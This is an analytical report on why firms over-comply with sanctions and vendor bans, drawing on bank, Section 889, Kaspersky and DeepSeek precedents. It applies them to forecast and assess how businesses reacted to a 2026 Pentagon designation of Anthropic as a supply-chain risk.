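| Expected tightening | A firm drops a Russian bank that is not yet on the list | No, unless it trusts the rules to last |
| Several governments | A firm follows the strictest of the US and European rules | Only if all of them are clear |
| Cost of checking | Checks on a small customer cost more than it earns | Only if they also make checking cheaper |
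| Reputation | Consumers object to any business in Russia | No |

Enforcement may be the hardest of these for a government to fix by explaining its rules. Several foreign banks removed the names of sanctioned countries or parties from payment messages before sending them to American banks. They argued that their own staff had already checked the payments and that the names would have caused needless delays. The argument failed, and many of them paid large fines. In Verdier's reading of these cases, a firm that operates close to the legal limit may appear to be hiding something, so it has reason to stay well within the law even if it loses business.

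A firm can also understand a rule and still be unable to tell whether it is complying. The US Department of Commerce fined FedEx for carrying packages in violation of export controls. FedEx replied that it moves millions of packages a day and does not know what is in them. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit accepted the department's view that it could penalize FedEx without proving that the company knew about the violations. Verdier suggests that for some firms in this position, the only practical way to control the risk may be to leave the market, even though they would then stop carrying thousands of lawful packages.

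Some banks have promised to do more than the law requires. To settle a criminal case in 2012, HSBC agreed to check payments in every country and currency against US sanctions lists, so branches that US sanctions did not bind had to apply them anyway. Much of what looked like excessive caution at HSBC was therefore compliance with the settlement.

Reputation mattered more after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By one count that Verdier cites, more than 1,200 companies left Russia or cut back their business there. Some, such as India's Tata Motors, came from countries that had imposed no sanctions. But a year later hundreds of Western companies were still there. Many companies that left faced the same sanctions as companies that stayed, so doubt about the rules cannot be the whole explanation.

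Research on Europe identifies causes similar to those on Verdier's list. Van Essen's *Caught in the Middle* attributes over-compliance with EU sanctions to uncertainty and broad wording, but also to ethical concerns and public opinion. Gordon (2025) emphasizes the role of government more, arguing that firms retreat because governments heavily enforce ambiguous rules. Neither gives the share of departures that each cause explains.

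### When officials welcome over-compliance

Verdier thinks officials often have reason to accept it when firms treat narrow sanctions as broad ones. Firms with valuable deals can pay for legal advice or ask the Treasury for guidance, so the most important lawful trade may survive. Writing precise rules for the rest takes effort that officials may prefer to spend elsewhere.

Precise rules can also help people evade sanctions. If the Treasury published exactly which ownership structures it would not pursue, Russian companies would adopt them. Vague rules let officials act against schemes they did not foresee. Verdier also suggests that agencies may be responding to lawyers and compliance consultants, who earn more when rules are hard to understand. He reports, but does not endorse, some commentators' accusation that US regulators use ambiguity deliberately.

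He distinguishes sanctions from rules against money laundering. When a bank refuses an honest customer's payment, it does nothing to stop money laundering. Sanctions on a country's energy or banking sector are meant to cause economic pain, including to people who have done nothing wrong. If more firms leave, that may add to the pressure the government wanted.

Smith and Poplin (2023) argue in *Keeping Sanctions “Smart”* that the US government did not foresee how cautious companies would become, and that the results have undermined its foreign policy goals. *Methinks Thou Dost Comply Too Much*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes growing concern at the Treasury that banks are avoiding legitimate transactions.

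These views conflict less than they seem to, because an American official may be glad when a bank drops a Russian arms supplier's unlisted partner but dismayed when it refuses to process a payment for grain. Verdier himself notes that in 2022 policymakers were reportedly surprised by how quickly companies left Russia and by the effect on food and energy markets. A vague rule gives officials little control over which deals firms abandon, so a wave of departures is weak evidence that a government intended it.

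Medicine is the clearest case of firms withdrawing from trade when doing so serves no stated aim of the sanctions. US sanctions programs usually permit trade in medicine under certain conditions. Yet patients in Iran with thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, have struggled to get essential drugs because suppliers feared US fines, according to *How (Over)Compliance by Private Actors Can Violate the Right to Health* (2023), an article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog.

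### Did firms return when governments lifted or clarified the rules?

If doubt about the rules were the only cause of withdrawal, a trustworthy explanation would bring firms back. Ending the sanctions should do even more, because it removes the prohibition as well as the doubt. Along with the sanctions on Iran and Russia, Crozet and colleagues studied two cases in which sanctions were eased. The European Union eased its sanctions on Myanmar in 2012, and the United States relaxed some of its restrictions on Cuba in 2015. French and EU law had never banned French firms from exporting to Cuba.

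| Change | French exporters in an average month, two years before | Two years after | Estimated effect of sanctions on exporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sanctions on Iran, 2012 | 457 | 276 | −39% |
| New sanctions on Russia, 2014 | 1,922 | 1,480 | −23% |
| Sanctions on Myanmar eased, 2012 | 33 | 44 | −11% |
| US restrictions on Cuba eased, 2015 | 59 | 60 | No clear effect |

Eleven more exporters a month is a large percentage increase for Myanmar, but much of the rise reflected the country's growing demand. In the model, the end of sanctions accounts for only a small part. Ending sanctions helped newcomers more than firms already selling there. In Cuba, almost nothing changed when sanctions eased. Crozet and colleagues offer three explanations: the American threat may never have worried French firms much, the easing may have been too slow and uncertain to justify new investment, or decades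 of restrictions may have left too few business ties to revive.

The two countries are a small and unusual sample. Both had been largely closed for a long time, and in Cuba the easing lasted only until 2017. A firm should find it easier to return after two months away than after twenty years. The results show that lifting a restriction does not automatically reverse its effect, but they do not show how fast firms would return after a short restriction.

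The European Union and the United Nations lifted most of their sanctions on Iran in January 2016 under the nuclear agreement. The United States lifted many secondary sanctions but kept most of its ban on American dealings with Iran. In May, Secretary of State John Kerry told European bankers in London that they were free to do legitimate business with Iran. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer, who had overseen sanctions at the Treasury, replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that HSBC had no intention of doing any new business involving Iran.

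Levey knew the rules as well as anyone, so HSBC did not refuse out of ignorance. It was still bound by its 2012 settlement, and Kerry did not speak for prosecutors or for the next administration. HSBC's caution later looked justified, because the United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed most of its sanctions, which would have forced a bank that had returned in 2016 to leave again. HSBC's criminal settlement means it is not typical of all European banks, but its case shows why assurances about current rules may not persuade a firm to resume trade.

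On August 30, 2016, the US Treasury tried to reassure banks that held accounts for foreign banks. It explained that the largest penalties had generally punished serious violations over a long period, often with deliberate evasion. The law firm Steptoe called this cold comfort. In the same statement, the Treasury reminded banks that they might have to ask for more information about the activity behind a foreign bank's payments, but it did not specify when. In the decision rule, the Treasury tried to lower p, the perceived risk of a penalty, but left C, the cost of checking, as high and as vague as before. Steptoe thought banks could hardly be blamed for continuing to de-risk.

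In December 2014, the European Commission made a more specific attempt. According to Crozet and Hinz, it responded to questions with a note confirming that Europeans could still process payments, provide insurance and issue letters of credit for sanctioned Russian entities, within the limits of the financial sanctions. The questions show that there was real doubt about what was allowed. The study of French firms ends that month, so it cannot show whether the note helped. The later study runs until the summer of 2016 and still finds 23 percent fewer exporters on average. Any recovery after the note was too small to restore the earlier numbers, although Russia's food embargo and the sanctions themselves were also still in force.

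A comfort letter is a government's written assurance that a particular transaction will not lead to a penalty. In 2020 Switzerland and the United States set up a scheme that used such assurances for sales of food and medicine to Iran. Exporters disclosed details of their business partners in Iran, and the US Treasury assured the Swiss bank involved that it could process the payments.

Such a letter is more useful to a bank than a speech because it names the deal and the bank can show it to an examiner. But it covers only what the exporter has disclosed. Each approved channel also takes time and paperwork, so the process suits a large shipment of cancer drugs better than a charity's monthly payroll. A letter can settle a bank's doubt about one payment without changing its policy toward the country.

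In December 2022 the Treasury issued general licences for aid across its sanctions programs. A general licence permits a whole class of transactions without separate applications. The Treasury also told banks that they could rely on information they already had in the ordinary course of business, unless they knew or had reason to know that a payment fell outside the licence. Banks then had less checking to do and saw less risk in these payments.

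Verdier, writing a few months later, expected the licences to have only a limited effect because they allow a bank to make a payment but do not require it to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank earns $30 on a charity's transfer and the licence cuts the cost of checking it from $200 to $50. The bank still loses $20, so it has no commercial reason to accept. A bank that has already closed its business in the country would also have to rebuild it. Verdier suggests that governments may need to subsidize the checks, and clearer rules cannot substitute for that subsidy.

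The United States ended its main Syria sanctions program at the end of June 2025, though some restrictions remained. Syria could become a better test than Cuba because the change was much broader. Kanfash (2025), published in *Beyond Compliance Symposium* that December, still presented Syria as the leading example of harm from over-compliance. Such harm can build up over years of sanctions, so the example does not show how many banks had returned by then. A good test would need to compare banks' Syrian accounts and payments before and after June 2025, and separate banks that stayed away because they feared US penalties from those that saw too little profit in a country damaged by war.

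## What do the precedents predict for firms far from defense?

Earlier American bans on technology suppliers are closer comparisons than banking or sanctions, because the firms that reacted were choosing a vendor. These bans suggest that defense contractors and their suppliers would go further than the Anthropic designation requires. Most firms far from defense would consult their lawyers, perhaps delay a purchase or pay for a second model, and keep Claude. One large difference is that the earlier vendors were Chinese or Russian, and their customers had security reasons of their own to leave.

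### Section 889 and the contractor's whole business

Section 889 of the defense authorization act for 2019 covers telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from five Chinese companies, including Huawei and ZTE. Part A stops federal agencies from buying the equipment. Part B, which took effect on August 13, 2020, stops them from contracting with a company that uses it as a substantial or essential part of any system, even in work that has nothing to do with the government. A furniture maker that sells desks to the Treasury and runs its warehouse network on Huawei routers would have to replace the routers, get a waiver or stop selling to the Treasury.

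Part B is the nearest legal precedent for Hegseth's post, since both extend to a contractor's commercial business. But Part B came with several things the post lacked: two years between its passage and its effective date, exceptions and a waiver process written in by Congress, and an implementing rule that limited contractors' search to information they already had.

That rule, in the Federal Register (2020), put the cost to business at a minimum of $12 billion in the first year and $2.4 billion in each later year. Nearly all of the first-year figure came from one form, on which a company declared in every offer whether it used the equipment:

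3 hours × $94.76 an hour × 102,792 contractors × 378 awards each ≈ $11 billion

Officials expected agencies to spend another $11 billion reviewing the declarations. They left out the cost of finding and replacing the equipment, because they had no reliable data on it.

The government then let companies make the declaration once a year (Nextgov, *Government Reduces Representation Burdens for Supply Chain Rule Banning Some Chinese Equipment*, 2020). The estimated paperwork fell by about 98 percent, from the 117 million hours a year implied by the 2020 formula to 1.8 million in a Federal Register notice (2026), while the ban stayed in force. In the decision rule, this lowers C, the cost of checking and certifying. A software supplier that gets a separate questionnaire about Claude from every customer is in the same position as a contractor before this change.

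Most contractors chose to keep their government work. JD Supra (2020) described firms "large and small" working to certify by the deadline, because uncertified companies could not win new contracts. By the end of August, 81 percent of more than 10,000 companies on the General Services Administration's shared purchasing contracts had accepted the new terms, according to PubKGroup's *“Huawei Ban” Means Contract Modifications*.

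Accepting the terms may have been easy for many contractors, since a company that owned no Huawei equipment had nothing to remove. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2026) found little of it on government networks. Four of six agencies reported none, and a Pentagon scan in December 2025 found three devices. Claude is much more common, with almost one in five businesses in Ramp's data paying Anthropic in January 2026, so a ban on the Part B model would force far more contractors to choose between Claude and government contracts.

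Some firms might keep Claude and give up their government business. When officials wrote the 2020 rule, they expected some companies to stop selling to the government, and thought innovative technology firms were more likely to do so. A startup that earns $300,000 a year from one agency and writes most of its software with Claude could easily decide to drop the agency.

Part B also shows how a ban can affect suppliers it does not legally cover. Under the rule, the prohibition binds only companies that contract directly with an agency and does not flow down to subcontractors. But the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, assumed in *What is Section 889?* that the government would interpret Part B to bar prime contractors from dealing with subcontractors that used Huawei or ZTE equipment. The consultancy EY advised contractors to check their subcontractors through flow-down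 clauses, yearly certifications and periodic assessments.

Some of those checks were necessary anyway, because Part A does flow down. The rest were a sensible precaution, because asking suppliers for too much was safer for the contractor than asking for too little. A false declaration is a breach of contract, and Kim's *Mind Your Due Diligence* also discusses the risk of liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The number of contractors that followed the advice is unknown.

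### Customers who left Kaspersky and DeepSeek

On September 13, 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to find any products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky within 30 days and start removing them within 90. The order applied to "All Federal Executive Branch Departments and Agencies" (Department of Homeland Security, 2017) and placed no duty on shops or their customers.

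Three large retailers dropped the software anyway. Best Buy did so several days before the order, and a spokeswoman confirmed that the reason was Kaspersky's alleged links to Russian intelligence, according to *Best Buy drops Kaspersky products amid Russia concerns* (2017). Office Depot followed the day after the order and planned an in-store service for people who had already bought the software (Fox Business' *The Latest*). In October, Staples took it off the shelves of more than 1,200 stores, The Washington Times (2017) reported.

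In its complaint against the order, Kaspersky Lab (2017) valued all active federal licenses at less than $54,000, or 0.03 percent of its American subsidiary's annual US sales. Yet the company's North American sales fell by 8 percent in 2017, according to Business Standard, and by 25 percent in 2018, according to CyberScoop. That left sales 31 percent below their 2016 level, so almost all the lost revenue came from customers outside the order.

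Not all of those customers were over-complying, because from October 2018 a new rule barred contractors from using Kaspersky products to produce work for the government, as a court brief by Kaspersky Lab describes. The sales figures also come from the company, which blamed "unsubstantiated allegations" for the first year's fall.

Security experts disagreed about whether customers outside the federal government had a good reason to drop Kaspersky. Fox Business' *Worries hit consumer market over US ban of Kaspersky* quoted two of them. Nicholas Weaver of the University of California, Berkeley, called the federal ban prudent but thought that "for most everybody else, the software is fine". Michael Sulmeyer of Harvard pointed out that antivirus software has deep access to a computer and that there were "plenty of alternatives". KSL's *Confusion hits consumer market over US ban of Kaspersky* quoted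 another expert, who expected most companies to switch because it was "an easy risk mitigation to make".

The 2017 order was also clear about whom it covered. A family that returned its antivirus software had no reason to fear a penalty, so doubt about the order's legal reach cannot explain the return. The accusation itself spread to private customers. A senior Homeland Security official welcomed this, calling the order "a fairly strong signal" when asked what consumers should know.

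DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, met similar resistance in January 2025, within a week of its chatbot topping Apple's download chart. The security company Armis said about 70 percent of its customers had asked for blocks on DeepSeek. At Netskope, another security company, 52 percent of clients were blocking the site completely. Claims Journal (2025) reported both figures and quoted an Armis executive who said the biggest concern was data leaking to the Chinese government. DeepSeek's privacy terms said it stored data in China.

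Those percentages overstate what ordinary businesses did, because companies that hire security firms are more cautious than average. Blocking a free website that employees have just started using is also much cheaper than ending a contract. Most of these companies were under no government order to block DeepSeek, so they were managing a risk to their own business.

The Kaspersky losses are too high a benchmark for losses among Claude's commercial customers. Retailers had reason to worry about Russian or Chinese access to their customers' data regardless of what Washington did, but a retailer that uses Claude to answer questions about late parcels doesn't share the Pentagon's worry about how the model will behave during a military operation.

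### How an AI buyer differs from a bank

The research on banks found that they dropped customers whose business did not cover the cost of checking them or the risk of a large fine. An AI buyer differs from a bank in six ways that affect how much it will over-comply.

| Point of comparison | Bank deciding on a customer | Firm deciding on an AI vendor | Over-compliance by the AI buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
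| Profit from the relationship | Often less than the cost of checks | From almost nothing to a large share of output | Less likely for heavy users, likelier for light users |
| Ease of replacement | No replacement needed | Often has another vendor already | Likelier than if switching were hard |
| Supervision of the choice | Examiners review it | Usually nobody outside the firm does | Less likely, except at regulated firms |
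| Penalties | Fines of up to $8.9 billion | No comparable fine, but contractors could lose military work | Less likely, except among contractors |
| Visibility of use | Payments leave records | Outsiders can rarely see it | Less likely, except where a firm has to certify |
| Access to courts | HSBC settled and accepted extra duties | Anthropic sued and won in one of two courts | Less likely |

A bank can drop its least profitable customers without much thought because it has thousands of others, but a company usually has only a few AI vendors. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that in August 2026 the heaviest users, the top 1 percent of firms, spent about $7,200 per employee per month on AI from all vendors. Someone senior at such a firm would examine a decision to drop Claude, while a light user may leave it to a compliance officer.

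Most companies never have to justify their choice of software to an official. Banks are an exception, because they answer to supervisors for the risks they take on. A bank examiner may also ask why a bank serves a particular customer, and banks' compliance staff are already used to refusing doubtful cases.

Penalties differ in kind as well as size. After 2014, a bank could use published fines to estimate what a violation might cost. None of the orders against Anthropic sets a fine for a customer, so a firm with no government contracts has no obvious sum to lose, whereas a contractor could lose its military business.

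When it is hard to tell which AI model a product uses, a customer of Anthropic is harder to catch, but an honest firm also finds it harder to say with confidence whether it uses Claude. Officials who searched for Chinese equipment told GAO that manufacturers were reluctant to share information about their supply chains, which made it harder for one agency to tell what its own devices contained. They also lacked a complete list of the banned companies' affiliates. A contractor looking for Claude has to search for only one company's name, but it may have dozens of software products whose makers do not disclose which model they use. If it has to certify all of them, the easiest solution may be to demand that every product be free of Claude.

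Kaspersky's lawsuits did not reassure its customers. The D.C. Circuit affirmed their dismissal in November 2018 (Justia, *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, 2018), more than a year after the retailers had left. Anthropic won an injunction less than a month after Hegseth's post, early enough to influence customers who had paused but not yet cancelled. Anthropic's later loss in Washington weakens this protection for contractors, but the California judgment removed the only text that might have covered a retailer.

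For an ordinary commercial buyer with no duty to certify, four of the six points favor staying with the vendor. The main point in favor of leaving is that the vendor is easy to replace.

### What a second vendor changes

Buying from more than one AI vendor was already common before the designation. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that 16 percent of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in January, twice the share a year earlier. About 79 percent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Each vendor lost about 4 percent of its business customers a month.

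Leaving a restricted vendor is cheaper for a firm that already uses a second one. In the earlier example, an advantage of $2 million a year gave the contractor a break-even risk of 1 percent. Suppose $800,000 of that advantage was the cost of switching, spread over several years. If the contractor's staff already use OpenAI's models, most of that cost disappears. The advantage falls to about $1.2 million and the break-even risk to 0.6 percent.

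But a second vendor also makes it safer to stay. The earlier retailer would leave if it estimated more than a 20 percent yearly chance of needing a $1 million emergency replacement for Claude. If it already had an OpenAI account running, an emergency switch might cost only $250,000. The retailer would then stay unless the chance exceeded 60 percent, even if Claude's yearly advantage fell from $200,000 to $150,000.

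Multi-sourcing therefore makes a contractor that fears a penalty more likely to leave, but a retailer that fears losing its supply more likely to stay. Both can also shift some work to their other model without cancelling anything. This was harder for Kaspersky's customers because few people run two antivirus programs at once.

Such shifts are hard to detect in customer counts. According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), Ramp's index counts a business as an adopter if it made any payment for an AI product that month. A firm that moved 90% of its work from Claude to another model would still count as an Anthropic customer. The index also covers only businesses in Ramp's transaction data, which may not resemble the defense industry.

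At the 4 percent churn rate, about 40 of every 1,000 Anthropic customers would leave in a normal month for reasons unrelated to the government, and 39 percent would leave within a year if the rate held steady. A reporter who looked for companies that dropped Claude in March 2026 would therefore have found many even if the designation had had no effect.

Over-compliance should raise the monthly rate above that baseline. In a sample of 10,000 customers, chance alone would typically move the rate by about 0.2 percentage points, so a rise from 4 to 5 percent would stand out. The rise alone would not establish over-compliance, because a competitor's new model or a price cut could have the same effect.

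Buying from both companies has become more common since then. January's figures imply that about 41 percent of the businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic were paying both. In May, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) put the share at 52 percent and described switching costs as low. Ramp found that different teams often prefer different models, which gave firms a good commercial reason to buy both, so the increase alone doesn't show that they feared legal trouble.

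### Forecasts for six groups

These forecasts cover the first few months after a designation like the one in March 2026. "Exit" means a firm stops using the vendor, at least for the work described.

| Group | Expected reaction | What would refute the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Prime contractors | Inquiry within days and exit from Pentagon work, then a pause or smaller contract in commercial work | Their commercial use of Claude changes no more than that of similar firms without Pentagon work |
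| Contractors' suppliers | Inquiry after a customer's questionnaire, then exit if they cannot separate military work | Suppliers that received no such request leave just as often |
| Software companies that build on Claude | Second vendor, with another model for government customers | Many remove Claude for all customers, or few offer an alternative |
| Regulated firms such as banks and hospitals | Inquiry and a pause in new purchases, while existing use continues | They keep signing new contracts as fast as unregulated firms, or cancel existing ones in large numbers |
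| Firms with no federal business | Inquiry at most, and sometimes a second vendor | Their monthly churn stays at 5 percent or more with no change in price or quality to explain it |
| Foreign buyers | Little at first, then a second vendor if they fear losing access | Sales abroad fall as sharply as US sales before any order restricts exports |

The forecast for prime contractors is the best supported. They have the most to lose, and Section 889 shows that most will accept new terms quickly to stay eligible. Dropping the vendor from Pentagon work is compliance, so we can only test for over-compliance by looking at how they respond in their commercial business.

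If the chain of certificates is why suppliers drop the vendor, they should have received a request first. Advice on Section 889 gives good reason to expect such requests. If suppliers leave without being asked, copying or political fear is a better explanation.

Software companies would lose more than most buyers by leaving the vendor, because replacing a model can mean testing and rewriting a product. They also have more customers to satisfy, and offering a choice of models lets them keep a Navy contractor as a customer without taking Claude away from everyone else. The most likely exception is a small company that can't afford to maintain two versions.

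The forecast for regulated firms is the least certain. Banks' caution about customers may not carry over to software, which their supervisors treat as a different risk. Hospitals vary because only some treat patients under a federal contract. A pause would probably end once a firm's lawyers had confirmed that the designation did not apply, unless a supervisor mentioned Anthropic by name. In that case banks could leave suddenly, because many answer to the same supervisor.

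Firms with no federal business provide the clearest test of the theory, since they have no military revenue at stake. To leave Claude, they would need to believe an accusation that has little to do with their own use, or fear officials' displeasure for other reasons, so they may not leave in the numbers Kaspersky's losses might suggest. If many did leave, it would mean that reputation or political fear matters much more than the decision rule implies.

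Kaspersky's sales held up better abroad than in the United States. In 2017 they fell by 2 percent in Europe, and strong sales in Latin America and Russia helped lift total revenue by 8 percent. Foreign companies react when they share the concern behind a restriction. Information Age (2025) reported that almost 70 percent of Netskope's surveyed Australian customers had banned DeepSeek outright. A Danish retailer is unlikely to share the Pentagon's concern about Claude in combat. It has more reason to worry that Washington could cut off its access to Claude, and a second vendor, perhaps one outside the United States, protects it against that.

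## What did Claude's customers do after the designation?

Some defense contractors began to leave Claude within a week of the February 27 posts, and a few commercial customers paused or shrank deals. In the same weeks, the share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose faster than before. Nobody has measured how fast it would have risen without the orders, so the size of any over-compliance is unknown.

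### What Anthropic's executives told the court

Three Anthropic executives gave sworn statements about the damage when the company sued on March 9, ten days after the posts. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, printed extracts that Reuters had compiled. The most detailed came from Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer.

| What Smith reported | Value | Was it over-compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupted talks with financial institutions | About $180 million combined | Possibly, though some talks may only have been delayed |
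| A paused contract | $15 million | Possibly |
| A smaller contract with a financial technology (fintech) company | Cut from $10 million to $5 million | Probably |
| A partner's switch to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project | More than $100 million in expected revenue | Probably not, since agencies were dropping Claude |
| Worried inquiries from more than 100 enterprise customers | None given | No, since an inquiry is not a lost sale |

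These amounts total about $300 million if none of them overlap. Only $5 million of that is a completed cut to a commercial contract. The talks and the paused contract could still have ended in sales, and Smith made his statement too early to know whether they did.

The fintech company is the clearest case because it gave a reason. It told Anthropic that the "situation" with the Pentagon made it unwilling to commit to spending more on Claude. But halving a contract is an odd response to the fear of a penalty, since a $5 million contract would have violated Hegseth's post as much as a $10 million one. A smaller commitment makes more sense if the customer doubted that Anthropic could keep supplying its models, or wanted to keep money available for a second vendor. The company may also have used the dispute to bargain.

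Smith and his colleagues worked for the plaintiff, Anthropic, which needed to show harm that a later payment could not repair. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, called the effect on sales to non-governmental customers "real but incalculable", wording that helps meet that test. The amounts are probably accurate, because false figures in a sworn statement would have been a serious risk. The greater problem is that the executives chose which customers to describe and had no reason to mention those that signed as planned.

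Four days before the lawsuit, Amodei had assured customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected. He was describing the designation's legal reach, while Smith was describing how customers had reacted, so both could be right. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, adjusted his forecast of lost revenue for "how likely any given customer is to take a maximal reading", so it includes some losses from customers going further than the designation required.

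### What the courts accepted

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the main facts about customers as undisputed. She wrote that defense contractors whose government work used Claude began to reassess their reliance on Anthropic before the March 26 injunction, and that many were looking to end it. She also listed the inquiries and the Food and Drug Administration project. Her account of the harm does not mention the $180 million in talks, the paused contract or the fintech company, so Smith is the only source for the commercial losses.

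The government did not dispute Anthropic's account of how its customers reacted, but that does not mean anyone checked it. The government had no access to Anthropic's sales files. Its defense rested on national security and on the argument that the dispute was about a contract, not speech, so it had little to gain by arguing over what one fintech company had spent. It also did not dispute that the orders would discourage an ordinary person from speaking out. That is a legal test of whether the government has chilled speech, and it does not require proof of lost sales.

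Trade associations for government contractors gave the court evidence that did not come from Anthropic. They described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and members having to re-engineer products they sold to the government. The associations had a stake in the case because they feared the Pentagon could treat their members the same way. Still, their account supports the claim that contractors reacted quickly. It is less useful for measuring over-compliance because the orders may have required contractors to re-engineer products for the Pentagon.

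The D.C. Circuit gave the damage less weight when it refused to suspend the other designation on April 8. Its judges described "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026). They also found that "the precise amount of Anthropic’s financial harm is not fully clear", Broadband Breakfast reported. They did not examine why particular customers had hesitated.

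### What contractors and cloud companies said in public

Lockheed Martin, which makes military aircraft and missiles, said within a week that it would follow the orders and look to other AI vendors. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Lockheed expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single vendor. In terms of the decision rule, Claude's advantage to Lockheed was small and the possible loss was enormous. Lockheed did not distinguish between its Pentagon work and the rest, but most of its business is military, so it was largely complying with the orders.

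Microsoft, another Pentagon supplier, said that its lawyers had studied the rule and that it "can continue to work with Anthropic on non-defense related projects". This was the correct reading of the statutes, but it contradicted Hegseth's post, which was still in force. Microsoft evidently judged that the Pentagon could not or would not enforce the post. Its public statement gave lawyers at smaller contractors a prominent example to cite.

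Google's position was less formal. Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic* quotes Brian Delahunty, a vice president of engineering at Google, as saying he had "no plans, in terms of the responsibility I have, to change anything". He was describing his own plans, not a legal conclusion. Multiple Fortune 500 companies also told Axios they were not currently changing their Anthropic contracts. A company that had paused a purchase would have had less reason to talk to a reporter, so these replies cannot show how common pauses were.

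Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Axios that having to remove Claude for a policy or regulatory reason would be "a big deal" because such changes are hard to make. That is one reason to stay, and it fits the forecast that heavy users would do so, but it also means some customers may have stayed only until they could prepare a replacement.

### How many businesses paid Anthropic?

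Ramp, the corporate-card company, publishes the share of its business customers that pay each AI vendor. Anthropic's share was growing unevenly before the dispute. It reached 14.3 percent in October 2025, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, and gained only 0.8 percentage points in November, according to Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*. Ramp reported that it rose from 16.7 to 19.5 percent in January 2026.

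Anthropic gained a record 4.9 points in February, according to Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*. The orders came on the second-to-last day of that month, so they cannot explain the gain. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reports a gain of 6.3 points in March. In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time, according to Ramp Economics Lab's *Anthropic beats OpenAI*.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ramp's method | What happened |
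|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | Old | Negotiations with the Pentagon |
| February | 24.4% | About 35% | Old | Trump's and Hegseth's posts on February 27 |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% | Old | Two designations, then Lin's injunction on March 26 |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | Old | D.C. Circuit left one designation in force |
| May | 41.0% | 39.5% | New | |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | New | Export order on two models |
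| September | 43.7% | 40.6% | New | D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on September 25 |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | New | |

The June figures are from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Kharazian's (2026) *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* gives the October figures, and the changes it reports imply the September figures.

Anthropic's jump from 34.4 percent in April to 41.0 percent in May comes mostly from a change in method. Ramp Economics Lab's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) describes updates meant to capture more of what enterprises spend, and puts Anthropic's real gain in May at 2.5 points. The other 4 points or so came from payments that the old method missed. The same calculation implies that the old method missed about 7 points for OpenAI.

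OpenAI had raised a similar objection to the April result. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* quotes a spokesperson saying of the company's large deals, "These are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card". Ramp also counts invoices, but its revision suggests that the objection was partly right. The reported changes imply revised April shares of about 38.5 percent for Anthropic and 39.6 percent for OpenAI, so Anthropic would have overtaken OpenAI in May instead. Ramp nevertheless described Anthropic as "remaining the leader" in May. It is uncertain which company led in April, but Anthropic grew under both methods.

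Data from Okta, which sells the software that many companies' employees use to log in to their work applications, show a similar rise. In Okta's Enterprise AI Index, Anthropic passed OpenAI in enterprise accounts in March and in monthly active users in April. Okta counts accounts and active users rather than payments, so a peculiarity of Ramp's card data is unlikely to explain Anthropic's rise.

Large contracts also grew. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) reported in June that more than 1,000 customers had Anthropic contracts worth over $1 million a year. It estimated that existing customers were spending at least 40 percent more than a year earlier, even counting those that had cut back or left. At that rate, $12.5 million of other contracts would grow by $5 million in a year, replacing the amount that the fintech company cut.

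New customers give better evidence than existing ones that most firms were not afraid, because existing customers may stay to avoid the expense of switching. A firm buying its first AI product can choose OpenAI at no extra cost, yet many of March's new customers chose Anthropic while Hegseth's post was still in force.

### How losses could hide inside the growth

Ramp's index was poorly suited to detecting departures in March because it counts any firm that paid during the month. A firm that paid on March 1 and cancelled on March 10 still appeared as a customer and would not have dropped out of the total until April. By then Lin's injunction had removed the contractor ban, and some firms that had paused may already have resumed.

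The published shares also combine customers gained and lost, so departures could have risen after the orders even though the total grew. In January, Anthropic was losing about 4 percent of its business customers a month. With 24.4 percent of businesses paying for Anthropic in February, that rate would reduce its share by about 1 percentage point in March. If the orders doubled the rate, Anthropic lost another point because of them, and its share would otherwise have risen by 7.3 points instead of 6.3.

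Firms with the strongest reason to leave may be too few to noticeably change Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses. Suppose 1 percent of those businesses did Pentagon work and were as likely to use Claude as the rest. If they had all cancelled, Anthropic's share would have fallen by only a quarter of a percentage point.

The index also cannot show when a firm spends less, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* pointed out. The fintech company that halved its contract would therefore still count as one customer. This matters because spending is so uneven. Kharazian found that 1 percent of businesses supplied 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in October. Firms in the top 1 percent spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI that month, compared with $16.32 at the median firm. If one of these firms stopped buying, it would take about 625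 median firms of the same size to replace its spending.

Ramp's customers are also a poor sample of the firms that the orders threatened most. Anthropic did especially well among venture-backed companies, 66 percent of which paid it in March. A young software company with no military customers had nothing to lose under Hegseth's post, so by the decision rule it should have kept buying.

Ramp concluded from the March figures that businesses "shrugged it off", which is fair for its customers as a whole. It also concluded that this significantly weakened the credibility of the government's threat. That goes too far, because the reaction of firms that the threat cannot hurt shows little about whether it is credible to firms it could hurt, such as a shipbuilder.

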